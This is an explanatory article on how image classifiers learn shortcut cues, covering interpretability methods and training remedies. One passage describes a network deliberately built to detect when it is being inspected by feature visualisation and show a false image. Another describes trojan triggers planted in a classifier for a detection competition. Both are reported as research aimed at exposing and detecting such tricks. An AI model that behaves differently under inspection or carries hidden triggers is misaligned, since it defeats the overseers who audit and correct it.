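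Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the stock answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the model must identify the animal from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been altered. Both gains are small, the first perhaps because unblurred feathers or legs still show which animal it is.

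The main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, which raised their scores by 3.8 points on average, but didn't do so for the two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model's answer is based on the picture. *BaseRSI* (2026) quotes a model's reasoning about a picture of a five-legged dog: "The animal is walking, so all four legs should be visible." Other runs on the dog counted the legs one by one and reached five.

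Weak counting explains some mistakes, but probably not most of those about legs. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many plain dots a model could count and still be right about 80 percent of the time. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so most models should be able to count five legs, though legs overlap and the dots do not. When a picture has many small parts, a model may miscount because it cannot make them out. In one *BaseRSI* puzzle, commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, correctly counted 58 dark squares in a grid in only 5 of 21 runs. An open model was right in all five of its runs once it received the relevant corner of the picture in much finer detail.

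## Finding out which rule was learned

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing pictures and recording a network's answers. Researchers can also look inside the network, which is how they noticed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that use only the network's answers.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted test | Labelled pictures, changed in one respect | Accuracy, or how many answers change |
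| Covering parts | One picture with parts hidden | How far the score falls for each hidden part |
| Saliency map | One picture, one category, the network's gradients | A number for each pixel |
| Grad-CAM | The same, plus the last convolutional layer's feature maps | A coarse heatmap |
| Feature visualisation | One unit of the network, no picture | An artificial image that excites the unit |
| Concept vector | Example pictures of a concept, pictures of a category, one layer's activations | How often the concept raises the category's score |
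| Reading the weights | All weights and activations | A description of the computation |

### Shifted tests

A shifted test is the most direct of these methods, because it measures the failure itself. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned it into a score. Suppose a mark, such as a hospital's tag, goes with category j in the training pictures. The researchers take new pictures that lack the mark and that the network doesn't assign to j, add the mark, and count how many answers change to j:

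spurious score = P(answer is j with the mark | answer was not j without it)

In one experiment, researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to one category of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on a mark if it scored above 0.85 for that mark, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every mark.

To compute the score, experimenters must choose a mark to add, so it can only test a rule they already suspect. The other methods are mainly useful for finding possible rules, which a shifted test can then check.

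### Covering parts of the picture

In occlusion, a researcher hides one part of a picture behind a patch, records how far the score falls, and repeats this with the patch in other places. The result can depend on the colour of the patch. One rule for the 4-by-4 stripes was "horizontal if the two corner pixels match". In picture H, where both pixels are white, a black patch over one of them changes the answer to "vertical", but a white patch changes nothing. In H′, where both are black, only a white patch changes the answer. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that the pixel matters in H but not in H′.

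Occlusion can also miss a cue that appears twice. If a classifier labels an image "horse" whenever there is a tag in either of two corners, and an image has both tags, hiding one at a time never changes the label, so both tags look irrelevant.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, hid as much of a picture as they could without changing the network's answer. At each step they found the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least and replaced it with the average value over all pictures. On CIFAR-10 they kept the last 5 percent of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, and compared them with a random 5 percent.

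| | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, whole pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people shown images containing only the selected pixels classified 19.2 percent correctly. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, and conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical patterns in CIFAR-10 that are enough to classify its images.

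The second row is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure searches each picture for pixels that preserve the network's answer. The fourth row seems stronger because the new networks had never seen a whole picture, but a trained network chose their pixels, and the choice can reveal its answer. If it tended to keep pixels near the top of ships and near the bottom of horses, a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen without regard to the label. With 5 percent of the pixels, accuracy was about 50 percent, which is five times the guessing level but far below 92 percent.

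The selected pixels also differed between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached 25.8 percent on the same selections. Two versions of the search procedure found different pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures, and either set was enough for the network's answer. So pixels that are enough for an answer aren't necessarily the ones the network uses when it sees the whole picture.

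In the ImageNet results, about 9 percent of a photograph was enough on average for an Inception network to reach 90 percent confidence, and those pixels lay mostly near the borders. For a pizza they were on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. This is a good reason to suspect that the network relies on backgrounds, but showing that it does would require photographs of pandas without bamboo.

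### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for how much the category's score S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

For a linear classifier, the map is the list of weights. The classifier trained on H and V therefore has the same map, the grid H − V, for every picture, including the moved stripes that it gets wrong. Researchers often drop the sign of each number, which would turn this map into a checkerboard and make it hard to guess that the task was about stripes.

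Several variants try to make the maps cleaner:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's number by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the difference between the picture and the blank.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every rectifier on the way back from the score to the pixels.

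On H, gradient times input marks only the four white pixels with a weight of +1. It leaves out the four black pixels with a weight of −1 because their value is zero, although turning any of them white would lower the score as much as turning one of the marked pixels black.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map's Z positions, uses the averages as weights, and drops negative totals:

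αₖ = (1/Z) · sum over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Grad-CAM cannot display missing evidence. The hand-built stripe network, for example, counts vertical differences and answers "horizontal" when it finds more than 6. Its "horizontal" score rises by 1 with each difference, so both weights are 1 and the heatmap for H marks all twelve differences. The network answers "vertical" when it finds too few differences. Its "vertical" score falls by 1 with each difference, so both weights are −1 and the "vertical" heatmap is blank on every picture.

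### Sanity checks for the maps

People tend to trust a heatmap that outlines the animal. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two tests for saliency methods.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

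Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, and a version of Grad-CAM combined with it, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values in the map became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird after many more layers had been randomized. This is because multiplying by the input keeps the picture visible in the map regardless of what the network does.

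Adebayo and colleagues explain why gradient maps resemble edge detectors using a network of one random 3-by-3 filter, a rectifier and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even though the network is untrained.

The test can only rule out a method, because a map may depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on a transformer, finds low similarity, and goes further than the test allows by taking this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees.

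### Maps of networks with a planted tag

Adebayo and colleagues could check the pixels too, because they knew which of their networks relied on the planted marks. For a network that relies on a tag, the ideal map marks only the tag. They measured how closely each map resembled this ideal with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same for normal networks, which ignored the tag, on the same tagged pictures. A useful map should score high for the networks that relied on the tag and low for the normal ones.

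| | Hand X-rays, uses tag | Hand X-rays, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps barely distinguish the two networks. The plain gradient map even resembles the tag more closely for the network that ignores it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a heatmap could easily conclude that the network uses it when it does not. Guided backpropagation has the highest scores throughout, probably because a tag has sharp edges and the method marks edges anyway.

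The planted stripes gave similar results. All four methods struggled to show that the network relied on the background blur, which has no sharp outline to mark.

### Images made to excite a unit

A saliency map explains a classifier's answer for one picture, whereas feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit responds to in general. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, keeping the network's weights fixed. If the unit belongs to the category "feather", the resulting image may be full of feathers.

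The stripe classifier again shows the weakness. Its score for "horizontal" is highest, at +4, when the four pixels with positive weights are white and the four with negative weights are black. The other eight pixels don't affect the score. The horizontal picture H meets these conditions, and so does V′, a picture of vertical stripes. The image that best represents "horizontal" could have horizontal stripes, vertical stripes or no clear stripes, depending on how the search treats the other eight pixels.

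Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that deceive the method on purpose. They took a trained Inception network with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. A new unit A combines them, with k a very large number:

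A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

On a photograph, E is 1, the huge k suppresses the first term, and A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the second term vanishes, and the program produces a donut. Replacing the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a ResNet-50, the researchers made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image with no loss of accuracy.

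This requires someone who can alter the network and wants to mislead an inspector, which is unlikely in a toy experiment. The more worrying result concerns an unaltered Inception network. Geirhos and colleagues made an image to excite the final unit for each category, then compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from the "cat" image were no more similar to those from cat photographs than to those from photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third. The images therefore excite the final unit largely through different paths in the network than photographs do.

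They also prove that knowing which images give the highest and lowest activation is not enough to predict whether an arbitrary new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and even for a plain weighted sum of several inputs. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the images usually mislead. They advise using feature visualisation to find hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

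### Concept vectors and the zebra's stripes

Someone who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes would want to test for stripes directly, which is awkward to do with pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
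2. Pass them all through the network and record the activations in one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute how the zebra score h changes when the activations f(x) move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
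5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the change is positive: TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Suppose the layer has only two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph the gradient is (2, −1), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and more stripes would raise the zebra score. For another the gradient is (1, −1), so S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If 80 of 100 photographs give a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.8.

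A linear classifier finds some direction even if the "concept" pictures are a random collection, and that direction could get a high score by luck. To control for this, the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has nothing to do with zebras. They halve the required significance level to allow for two hypotheses. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

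The TCAV score counts only whether S is positive, so if stripes raised the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph, the TCAV score would be 1.0, the same as if stripes decided every answer. The TCAV score also depends on the layer. On the 4-by-4 grid, no weighted sum of pixels separates horizontal from vertical stripes in both phases, so a useful concept vector for "horizontal" can be computed from the two difference counts but not from raw pixels.

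The concept vector also comes from training a small classifier on example pictures, and that classifier can learn a shortcut too. If all the striped pictures are black and white, the vector may stand for "black and white". Kim and colleagues partly check for this by ranking other pictures on how closely they match the vector. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits and ties.

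The TCAV paper also reports a test in which the answer was approximately known. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and how often the caption was right varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had learned the object or the caption. TCAV scores followed these accuracies closely. For cabs, all four networks relied on the object, however often the captions were right.

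Fifty people used saliency maps to rate how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. They identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could reveal their planted tag and stripes, and that it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had trouble detecting the blurred background even when blur was one of the concepts they tested. If "tag" wasn't among the concepts, the scores for the others didn't indicate a problem.

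### A secret rule for handwritten digits

You can see which rule a linear stripe classifier learned by looking at one grid of weights. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, set a harder problem in 2023. He invented a rule that labelled about half of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as 1 and the rest as 0, and trained a small CNN on these labels. The network was 95.58 percent accurate on test images. Casper published the network without the rule and asked others to find it by examining the network. His hints included that the rule could be described in one sentence and that one particular image, a handwritten "1", might be helpful.

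Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it during a hackathon. They started from the end of the network, where 200 units feed into two output scores. The answer depends only on the difference between the scores, so they subtracted one output's weights from the other's, which gave a single direction in the space of the 200 units.

They then plotted the activations of all the images along the two directions in which they varied most, which captured about 90 percent of the variation. The points formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 lay near the corner, and images labelled 1 lay along the two arms.

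To find out what the arms stood for, they used feature visualisation. The images for whole directions were unclear, but many of those for the 200 individual units showed either a "1" or its negative. Units showing a "1" mattered along one arm, and units showing a negative "1" mattered along the other. Casper's hint image lay at the far end of the first arm. The most extreme image on the other arm was a "0", which didn't help them interpret that arm. When they fed in the hint image with black and white swapped, it fell exactly in line with the second arm.

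This suggested a rule that multiplies each pixel by the corresponding pixel of the hint image minus 0.5, then adds up the results. The label is 0 if the total falls within a middle band and 1 if it is above or below that band. With the best band they found, the rule matched 96.2 percent of the network's answers.

A rule that matches a network's answers may not describe how the network reaches them, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account by changing activations. They had counted 48 units that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They first set a group's activations to zero, but this failed because the units for the negative "1" have values below zero when they detect nothing. Zero therefore acted as a signal, and almost every image got the label 1. They then set each unit in a group to the lowest value it took on any image. Removing the 31 units for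 the negative "1" this way lowered accuracy to about 50 percent on images closer to the negative "1" and hardly changed it on images closer to the "1". Removing the 48 units for the "1" had the opposite effect.

Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent if the account is right. An idle unit could get its value from any image. A unit that should be inactive got its value from another image where it should also be inactive, and an active unit got its value from an image with nearly the same total. When they did this to all 200 units at once, 93 to 94 percent of the network's labels stayed the same, so the account left about 6 percent of its behaviour unexplained.

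In Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he confirmed the rule. He had measured each image's L1 distance to the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels, and assigned label 1 to small and large distances and label 0 to medium ones. This sounds different from what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found but is practically the same. If every pixel t of the hint image is either 0 or 1, and x is the corresponding pixel of the other image, then

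sum of |x − t| = (sum of t) − 2 · (sum of x·(t − 0.5))

The distance is a constant minus twice their total, so a band in the total is also a band in the distance. The equation also explains why the second arm ends in a "0", since a large round digit has a lot of white where the "1" has none.

Casper called the solution a clear win for this kind of analysis, but he regretted giving the image as a hint, because it allowed one person to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the hint too, though Casper is confident that they would have succeeded without it. The rule was also easy for a network to represent, because it compares every image with a single template. Still, feature visualisation was useful here despite its faults. The artificial images gave Heimersheim and Hobbhahn the idea of a "1" and its negative, which they tested by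 changing the activations.

In their second attempt, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied a small transformer that Casper had trained to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes by a more complicated secret rule. This time they worked out how the network computed its answers but not the secret rule. They argued that nobody could recover that rule from the network, because it had learned to label pairs by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted this as a solution. A network's weights can reveal only the rule it learned, which may not be the rule used to label the data.

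Small networks can also be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet fully explained. ARC has a stricter standard for explanations than most researchers do. An explanation should let someone estimate the network's loss from how the network works, without just running it on examples.

### Whether the methods help people find a shortcut

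Most classifiers don't come with a hint. Adebayo and colleagues therefore gave 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, a dog classifier to assess. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted mark. Participants saw the classifier's answers alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using it. The researchers told one group about possible planted marks and left the other in the dark. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifiers:

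| Explanation | Not told about marks | Told about marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

People who weren't told what to look for didn't clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. People who were told clearly rejected them only when shown TCAV explanations. Heatmaps lowered the rating by a point, but only to a middling 3. Explanations had seemed to work much better in the husky experiment, but the snow there was easy to see.

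*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts nobody has named in advance. It proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation do this. A good score would show which method carries the most information about a hidden shortcut, but a person would still have to notice that information in a real picture.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a competition, completed in March 2024, that judged entries by how well they helped people identify triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier. These triggers, known as trojans, were patterns or objects that made the classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the organisers. For each of 12 known trojans, entrants had to submit ten machine-made images or other clues, and the organisers planned to ask 100 contractors to identify the trigger from them. The success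 rate to beat was 49 percent on questions with eight options, according to Casper, whose team had tested the existing methods. A separate challenge was to find four secret trojans by any means.

A more recent benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods on how precisely they recover the parts of a language model that cause its answers, across four tasks and five models. It tests the methods that examine a network's internals most closely, but on text, so it can't show whether they would have found the tag on the horses.

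## Changing the data or the training so that the intended cue wins

Finding a shortcut doesn't remove it. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, the labels can't favour a rule that goes by the animal over one that goes by the background, just as they couldn't choose between the rules for the four-pixel cats and chickens. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the set of rules that such data cannot tell apart:

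F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε}

L(f) is the average loss of rule f on pictures like the training pictures, and ε is a small number. The animal rule and the background rule are both in the set. Changing the network may change which rule it learns, but only information from outside the labelled pictures can show which rule is the intended concept. The remedies differ in what information they add.

| What researchers add | Example | What they have to know |
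|---|---|---|
| Pictures that break the correlation | Cows on sand | Which cue to break |
| A record of the cue for every training picture | Training on the worst-off group | Which cue it is, and its value in each picture |
| Unlabelled pictures and a few answers from a person | Classifiers that have to disagree | The right answer where the classifiers disagree |
| A leaning built into the network | Filters that blur fine detail | Roughly what the unwanted cue looks like |

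### A few cows on sand

Take 100 cows and 100 camels, with all the camels on sand, and move a few of the cows from grass to sand. A background rule can still be certain that grass means cow. On sand, the best it can do is to give each animal a probability equal to its share of the sand pictures. With five cows on sand, "camel" gets 100/105, or 95 percent, and the average loss over all 200 pictures is

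(100 · ln(105/100) + 5 · ln(105/5)) / 200 = 0.10

A rule that always recognises the animal can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero. But animals are harder to recognise than sand, so the table also includes an animal rule that is wrong 4 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 96 percent.

| Cows on sand | Loss of background rule | Loss of animal rule, never wrong | Loss of animal rule, wrong 4% of the time |
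|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.17 |

If a rule based on the animal makes no errors, even one image of a cow on sand is enough to make it fit the training data better than a rule based on the background. If the animal rule is imperfect, it fits better only when there are more than about ten such images.

Two unwanted rules still fit all 200 pictures. One is "grass means cow, and on sand, look at the animal", which gives the wrong answer for a camel on grass, so the collection needs camels on grass as well. The other is "sand means camel, except in these particular pictures", which a large network can learn by memorising the exceptions. Exceptions may therefore help only partly, as they did with Malhotra and colleagues' planted pixel.

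The painted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues also break a correlation, in this case between texture and label, in nearly every training picture. Researchers can do this only when they can redraw the pictures.

### Training on the worst-off group

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of each kind are on the matching background, which gives four groups:

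| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 pictures. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ))

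θ stands for the network's weights and L₁ to L₄ for the average loss on each group. The algorithm keeps an importance for each group, and these add up to 1. At every step it multiplies a group's importance by e^(η × loss), rescales them all to add up to 1, and scales the correction to the network by the result. Suppose there are two groups with an importance of 0.5 each and losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With a step size η of 0.5, which is large but easy to calculate with, the new importances are 0.28 and 0.72, so the struggling group now has more than twice as much influence.

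Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each objective. The table shows average accuracy on new pictures, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
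| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the first row, both networks got every training picture right, so even the worst group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had little to correct. The second row uses a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength, which stops the network from memorising all the training pictures. Ordinary training then fits the large groups well and the small ones poorly. Even on the training pictures, its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for group DRO. On new pictures, the penalty made ordinary training worse and group DRO better.

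Small groups also generalise less well. In the group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The change raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

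Knowing the groups matters more than the exact training objective. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7 percent with ordinary training, 88.0 percent with pictures drawn equally often from each group, and 91.4 percent with group DRO.

All this requires someone to suspect the background and record it for every training picture, though rough knowledge can be enough. In a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for a related feature, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant features, giving 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the true gender labels and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

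Group DRO needs some pictures that break the correlation. When Lee and colleagues removed all the birds on mismatched backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set, accuracy on the worst group fell to 7.0 percent with ordinary training and 47.1 percent with group DRO, both below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

### Classifiers that have to disagree

Lee and colleagues designed a method called DivDis for this case. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set of pictures, and a person then chooses between them. The second set must include some pictures in which the cues don't appear together, such as cows on sand when the task is to tell cows from camels.

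The classifiers share one network and differ only in their last layer, called a head. Training combines three terms:

1. The usual loss on the labelled pictures. It makes each head fit the labels.
2. The mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled pictures. This measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and training lowers it.
3. A penalty on each head whose overall mix of answers on the unlabelled pictures departs from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels. It keeps a head from calling everything a cow.

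The total is the sum of the first terms plus λ₁ times the second and λ₂ times the third, where the experimenter sets λ₁ and λ₂. For two heads, the mutual information is

MI = sum over all pairs of answers a, b of p(a, b) · ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures for which the first head outputs a and the second outputs b. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads use the background, they always agree and MI is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one uses the animal and the other uses the background, all four pairs of outputs are equally common and MI is 0. The second solution has the lower total, so training favours it.

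Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler, but one head could then use the same cue as the other and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. The mutual information (MI) between the two heads would be 0.69, the same as for identical heads, which is why Lee and colleagues penalise MI.

The program picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the head that gets the most right is chosen. The main experiments used 16 labels, but one labelled picture, such as a cow on sand, can be enough in principle. One label was enough in a test with digits glued to photographs of cars and trucks. A person can also compare Grad-CAM heatmaps of the heads on a training picture, though heatmaps can mislead, as happened with the planted tags.

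On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst group. Training two separate networks and choosing the better one reached only 36.0 percent, because both had learned nearly the same rule. DivDis therefore depends on letting its heads disagree, not just on choosing between them afterwards.

The method did less well on harder tests. Lee and colleagues joined four small pictures together, each from a different collection and each enough on its own to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for each part was 99.4 percent for handwritten digits, 75.1 for house numbers, 66.1 for clothing and 53.4 for photographs. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so hardly any head had learned to use the photographs. With only two heads, the last three scores were lower. In practice nobody knows how many cues there are, so it is hard to choose the number of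 heads.

They also tried a shortcut that arose by accident. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

Choosing the unlabelled pictures also required some knowledge of the shortcut. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used a collection in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. For the X-rays, they selected pictures so that half showed a drain, which they couldn't have done without first thinking of drains.

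*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method that trains a series of classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on other data. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) object that training a set of models to disagree takes a lot of computation. Sharing one network among the heads reduces this, and Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

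### Concept extrapolation and the happy faces

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the start-up Aligned AI, arrived at a similar method from a more general question. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out that most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. For example, doctors defined death as the heart stopping until surgeons learned to stop and restart hearts. They call it model splintering when such features separate, and concept extrapolation when the old concept is safely extended to the new situation. Their example for classifiers has wolves on snow and foxes on grass, but the paper contains no experiments.

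Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank legend in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it failed on unlabelled pictures where the weather was less closely tied to the tanks. Their algorithm then used those pictures to produce a second classifier, which did recognise tanks. A person could see the difference between the classifiers from the two pictures on which they disagreed most. The evidence is rows of 30 sorted pictures, with no accuracy figures. A reader asked for technical details and was told they would be in a forthcoming paper.

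Aligned AI also published a benchmark, HappyFaces. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. The face and the word always match in the labelled pictures. Some unlabelled pictures are conflict images, such as a smiling face marked "SAD", and their share is called the mix rate. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the face and one for the word, without information about the mix rate. The score is the classifiers' accuracy on further pictures, including conflict images.

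A score of 0.75 means little, because an algorithm can reach it without separating the two cues. If all four combinations are equally common, two classifiers that both rely on the word are right on every picture in the word task and half in the face task, which averages 0.75. Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, one adapted to low mix rates. A commenter gave the company's score as 0.92. The company said it had yet to publish the method, so readers couldn't reproduce the score from the announcement, but they could test their own methods on the pictures.

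According to Aligned AI, DivDis works best when about half of the unlabelled pictures are conflict images. This follows from the formula for mutual information (MI). When only 10 percent are conflict images, a perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier still agree on 90 percent of the pictures, so their MI is 0.37 instead of 0. Training can lower it only by making at least one of them misclassify some pictures. A method that tolerates some agreement would be more useful in practice, because conflict images are usually rare.

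Commenters questioned what the benchmark measures. One argued that it was mainly a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and label the other two in both possible ways, producing the two classifiers. Another asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures to the word or the face. The suggested answer was to ask them not to, since cropping would use their own knowledge of the cues. The first commenter added that a buyer of a safety product would want such knowledge built in. The team replied that they meant the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring classifiers after release, in addition to the work of engineers who know the subject.

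In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses an even simpler task. Each picture shows a digit above a copy of itself, either two zeros or two ones. People see two cues, the upper digit and the lower one. The difficulty is that every curve of every zero is also enough to give the right label. Armstrong answers that the unlabelled pictures determine which cues count as separate. If some show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the upper and lower digits. If the left and right halves of digits vary separately instead, the candidates are different. A cue that never separates from the others in the unlabelled pictures will therefore stay hidden.

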